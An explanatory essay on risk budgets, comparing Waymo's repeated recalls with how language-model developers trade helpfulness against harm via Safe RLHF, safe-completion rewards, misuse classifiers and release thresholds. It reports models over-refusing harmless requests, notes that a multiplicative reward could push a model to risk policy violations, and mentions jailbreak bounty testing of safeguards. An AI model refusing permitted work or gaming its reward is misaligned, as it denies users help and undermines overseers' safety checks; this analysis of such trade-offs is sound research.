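A fault that returns after a repair is a warning even if nobody gets hurt. Waymo recalled cars in December 2025 because they passed stopped school buses, and again in June 2026 because a software fault let them enter closed construction zones. On 6 November 2026 US regulators opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus repair had worked, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). On 5 November, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway.

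The operator should decide before launch how it will respond if the system exceeds its budget, because after a bad quarter it will be tempted to make excuses for the results. For a small overrun, it can raise the weight on risk slightly. If the overrun comes from one kind of road or weather, it can keep the cars out of those conditions until it has fixed the fault and tested the repair. If it can't find the cause, or if the estimates are wrong, it should stop driverless trips and work out the budget again.

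California's response to the construction-zone incident was of the middle kind. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called driverless Waymos on freeways an "imminent hazard" and ordered them off, but let them continue on city streets. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) adds that the department cited repeated entries into active work zones, including similar incidents on 18 May, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so its 95% reduction in serious crashes does not show that the freeway trips were safe.

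## Applying the steps to language models

A robotaxi operator can measure harm in crashes per mile. A company that offers a language model, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in text, has no such simple measure, but it faces the same kind of trade-off. The utility is the help that users get. The harm comes mostly from what an answer or action enables somebody to do, such as break into a hospital's computers, and it often falls on people who have never used the model. The company could avoid this harm by making the model refuse every request, but then users would get no help.

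The hardest requests are "dual-use". An explanation of a software flaw helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the criminal who wants to exploit it, and the model usually can't distinguish their requests.

### A cap on harmful answers

Companies often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that this program scores highly. If people rank answers on a single scale, each person has to decide alone how much harm outweighs how much help.

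In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

One program, the reward model, learned to score helpfulness, R. Another, the cost model, learned to score harmfulness, C, with harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Ideally every answer would have a cost below zero, but training can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues capped the average:

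maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ c

They enforced the cap with an adjustable multiplier, much like the one for the simulated robots described earlier:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + αλ(E[C] − c)

In the third round of training, c was −3, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. With these values, an average cost of −1 would raise λ by about 8%, and one of −5 would lower it by about 8%.

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts, many of which the researchers had designed to provoke such answers. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the new model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale. A gap of that size normally means winning about 89% of comparisons. Alpaca-7B was evidently far from the Pareto frontier, so training could improve both safety and helpfulness.

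Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

As with a city-wide cap on injuries, a model can meet a cap on the average cost and still give a few terrible answers. Later methods address this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks a safety limit that holds with high probability, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

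In the third round, the cost model also got the safe-or-unsafe label wrong for about one answer in seven. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) attributes such errors to training on rankings, which forces the model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. Dai and colleagues' training also pushes the cost of every harmless answer below zero, which should limit this problem, but the error rate shows that it doesn't always work.

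Even with a perfect cost model, the cap would be hard to interpret. A pedestrian can understand a cap of 0.5 serious injuries per million passes, but a cap of −3 is a position on a scale that the cost model learned from rankings, and nobody can convert it into crimes or injuries.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was safe and then either answer or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this approach fails. They asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same electrical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model answered in full when the request looked like a technical calculation, but refused when it began by asking how to light the charge.

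Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer and not the request. The model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest something else. Its reward is:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the company's safety policy, both scored from 0 to 1. A severe or definite violation has an s of 0. The scores in this table are invented.

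| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer, borderline violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| General answer, no violation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly keeping to the safety policy, but the formula is less strict. The borderline answer beats the safe one because doubling helpfulness outweighs any loss of safety smaller than half. If the model can't predict how the grader will score an answer, it may also risk a violation. A full answer with a 30% chance of a severe violation has an expected reward of 0.7, more than a safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6.

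The last row resembles the driving rewards under which a crash scored no worse than staying parked, because a bare refusal scores as low as a dangerous answer. Yuan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting a clear explanation or a safe alternative as helpful, so a good refusal scores well above zero. Once s is 0, a more dangerous answer can't score any lower, so an answer that could help someone burn down a shed gets the same score as one that could help kill thousands, if both are definite violations.

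The measured results are still good. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The first pair of models in the table differed only in safety training, while the second pair, o3 and GPT-5, also differed in many other ways.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
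| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, safe-completion training did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

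### What a refusal costs

Companies now publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major model. The summaries of Anthropic's 2026 cards mostly describe the trade-off in words rather than numbers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal", meaning refusals of harmless requests, in tests on Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still answers harmful requests harmlessly at a high rate.

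Claude Sonnet 5 shows a clearer conflict between safety and utility. Anthropic found that on cybersecurity-related coding tasks, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

To calculate from such a result how many more harmless requests a model refuses for each extra malicious one, we need to know how many harmless requests users make for each malicious one. Suppose a new model refuses 8 percentage points more of the malicious requests and 3 points more of the harmless ones. If users make 1,000 harmless requests for each malicious one, the model refuses 30 more harmless requests for every 0.08 more malicious ones, a ratio of 375 to 1. If they make only ten, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1. Refusal rates from a test set therefore aren't enough to calculate this ratio. A company would also have to publish its estimate of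 the mix of requests in real use, which will differ between a homework helper and a tool for security testing.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

A company can also put a safeguard around a model after training it. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. A small group of trusted partners can use Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted.

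Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. One outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. The model complied with none of them, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards.

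We can estimate a rough price from these figures if we invent the missing ones. Take a million sessions, of which 50,000 fall back to the weaker model. Suppose that 50 of those are malicious, and that one malicious session in 10,000 would have led to a serious attack with Fable 5 but not with Opus 4.8. The safeguard then prevents 0.005 attacks per million sessions, so 10 million sessions get a weaker answer for each attack prevented. If each weaker answer takes ten more minutes of the user's time, that is about 1.7 million hours. At $20 an hour, the figure used earlier for travel time, the price is about $33 million per attack. That would be a low price for preventing an attack that shuts down several hospitals. But if only five of the 50,000 sessions were malicious, the price would be ten times as high, and nobody outside the company can check whether five or 50 is closer to the true number.

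The 5% average also doesn't show which users are most affected. At launch, Fable 5 fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, so a biologist could lose its help for much of the working day while a novelist never noticed the safeguard. The effect also depended on how people reached the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps went to Opus 4.8, but one sent through the API got no answer unless the developer had set up a fallback.

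In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong defends the safeguard by arguing that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5, so the practical alternative to getting Opus in 5% of cases was getting it in all of them. This is a fair reply to someone who wanted no safeguards, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the right setting, since the classifier could have been looser or tighter.

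Anthropic soon changed the setting. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and that much of the benefit went to ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the next model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because the company now let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs to exploit them.

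Improving a classifier's ability to distinguish patients from weapon-makers shifts the Pareto frontier, whereas the company moves along the existing frontier when it permits a kind of request it used to block, accepting some risk in return for more help. A single figure for the fall in false alarms combines both effects, so users can't tell how much of the improvement came from accepting more risk.

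Commercial pressure may have played a part. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models says its customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. But not every change loosened the safeguards. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was more capable at cyberattacks, and expected the model's classifiers to trigger more often than Opus 5's.

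Another early safeguard limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building advanced AI models. The lost benefit was hard to see, because users who don't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer can't report a false alarm. Willison (2026) drew attention to the safeguard in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the day after the launch. A day later, Anthropic changed it so that these requests fell back to an Opus model.

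### Thresholds for releasing a model

Before any of these settings matter, a company has to decide whether to release the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit for this decision. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A risk threshold concerns the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might require that the model raise the yearly chance of an attack with such a weapon by no more than a stated amount.

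A model's risk depends on who can use it as well as on how capable it is. A capable model that only a few vetted researchers can use may pose less risk than a less capable one that anyone can download.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used capability thresholds, and that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Anthropic still uses such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its 2026 system card. The company treats its model Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but not as having crossed the threshold for novel ones, and calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

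In the card, Anthropic also uses words to rate the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour, such as acting against its developers' intentions. Two weeks after publication, it corrected its summary of this risk from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the card. Readers can't tell whether "very low" means half the risk of "low" or a hundredth of it.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves the same freedom. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk the code specifies, a company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and it may add estimates of risk. It must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but words such as "moderate" are enough. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance in case its tests missed some of the model's capabilities.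 It may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

The code's rules on estimating and accepting risk contain no numerical limit, not even an indicative one like the EU's figure for automated cars.

### The argument over numbers

Koessler and colleagues recommend starting from a risk threshold and working back to a capability threshold. To see how this could work, suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. A simple model of the risk, with invented figures, multiplies four factors:

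20 groups attempting an attack × 50% that use the model × 1% that get past its safeguards × 0.1 percentage points of added success = 1 in 10,000

The company may then release a model that raises a group's chance of success by up to 0.1 percentage points, as long as the safeguards stop 99% of those who try. Without safeguards, the limit would be 0.001 percentage points. The calculation links a capability to the safeguards it requires, which a list of dangerous capabilities can't do by itself.

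A risk threshold also lets companies measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so they can check whether they are far stricter about one than the other. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to accept whatever risk an expensive model poses once it is ready. A threshold also leaves companies free to find cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

The main objection is that nobody knows the four factors well. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81, putting it between about 1 in 120 and 1 in 810,000. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the people who might misuse them.

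A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. If a company estimates its model's risk at 1 in 5,000, it can commission a new analysis of the attack or halve one factor, and an outsider would struggle to prove the lower figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving separate assessors separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

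Other industries offer little guidance on how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. That is a 100,000-fold range, compared with a 2,800-fold range for the robotaxi fleet.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. This seems right for the decision itself, but capability thresholds still depend on the uncertain factors. A company that releases a model past a threshold because its safeguards are good is still making an assumption about how many attackers will get through. It could at least publish that assumption as a range, even a very wide one.

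### What carries over from cars

The first two steps of a risk budget apply well to language models. Developers can write helpfulness and harm into an objective, and they can choose to penalize harm, cap it or do something in between, as Safe RLHF and safe-completion training show.

Setting the acceptable level of risk is harder because there is no good human benchmark. Human drivers crash at a known rate, but no person answers questions for millions of strangers. Anthropic instead asks whether a model gives attackers serious help that they couldn't get from other sources, such as a search engine. That baseline changes as other companies release models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. The agglomeration problem also applies here, because ten companies could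 each add a small risk and together add a large one.

Dividing the budget fails for a different reason. Requests and sessions are the obvious units of exposure, but one session with a skilled attacker may carry more risk than a billion sessions about recipes. The risks of single requests also can't simply be added up, because an attacker can split a dangerous task into twenty requests that each look harmless. Limits on single answers therefore don't limit the total risk. Anthropic keeps the traffic of its most capable models for 30 days partly to detect attacks that work across many requests. A yearly limit avoids choosing between requests and sessions, but as Koessler and colleagues note, developing a biological weapon can take several years, so the harm could come after the year in which the model helped.

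The question of who bears the risk is almost the same for language models as in the crosswalk example, with the people an attack might harm in place of the pedestrians. Special access for vetted researchers has no close parallel in that example. It can restore much of the lost benefit to biologists and security engineers without giving everyone the same help, though it favours people at established institutions.

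Checking is the weakest step. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report, but an attack may happen months after a conversation, and investigators may never learn that a model helped. Testing doesn't make up for this missing evidence. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders for breaking Fable 5's safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The rule of three doesn't give a failure rate for those 1,000 hours, because it assumes random attempts and real attackers look for a weakness. Once one attacker finds it, others can copy the method.

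Companies can check the utility side of the trade-off much faster than the safety side. They can count fallbacks every day, and frustrated customers complain within hours. A company that adjusts its safeguards only in response to what it can measure will therefore tend to loosen them. To counter this, it should decide in advance what evidence of misuse, including blocked attempts and near misses, would make it tighten them again.
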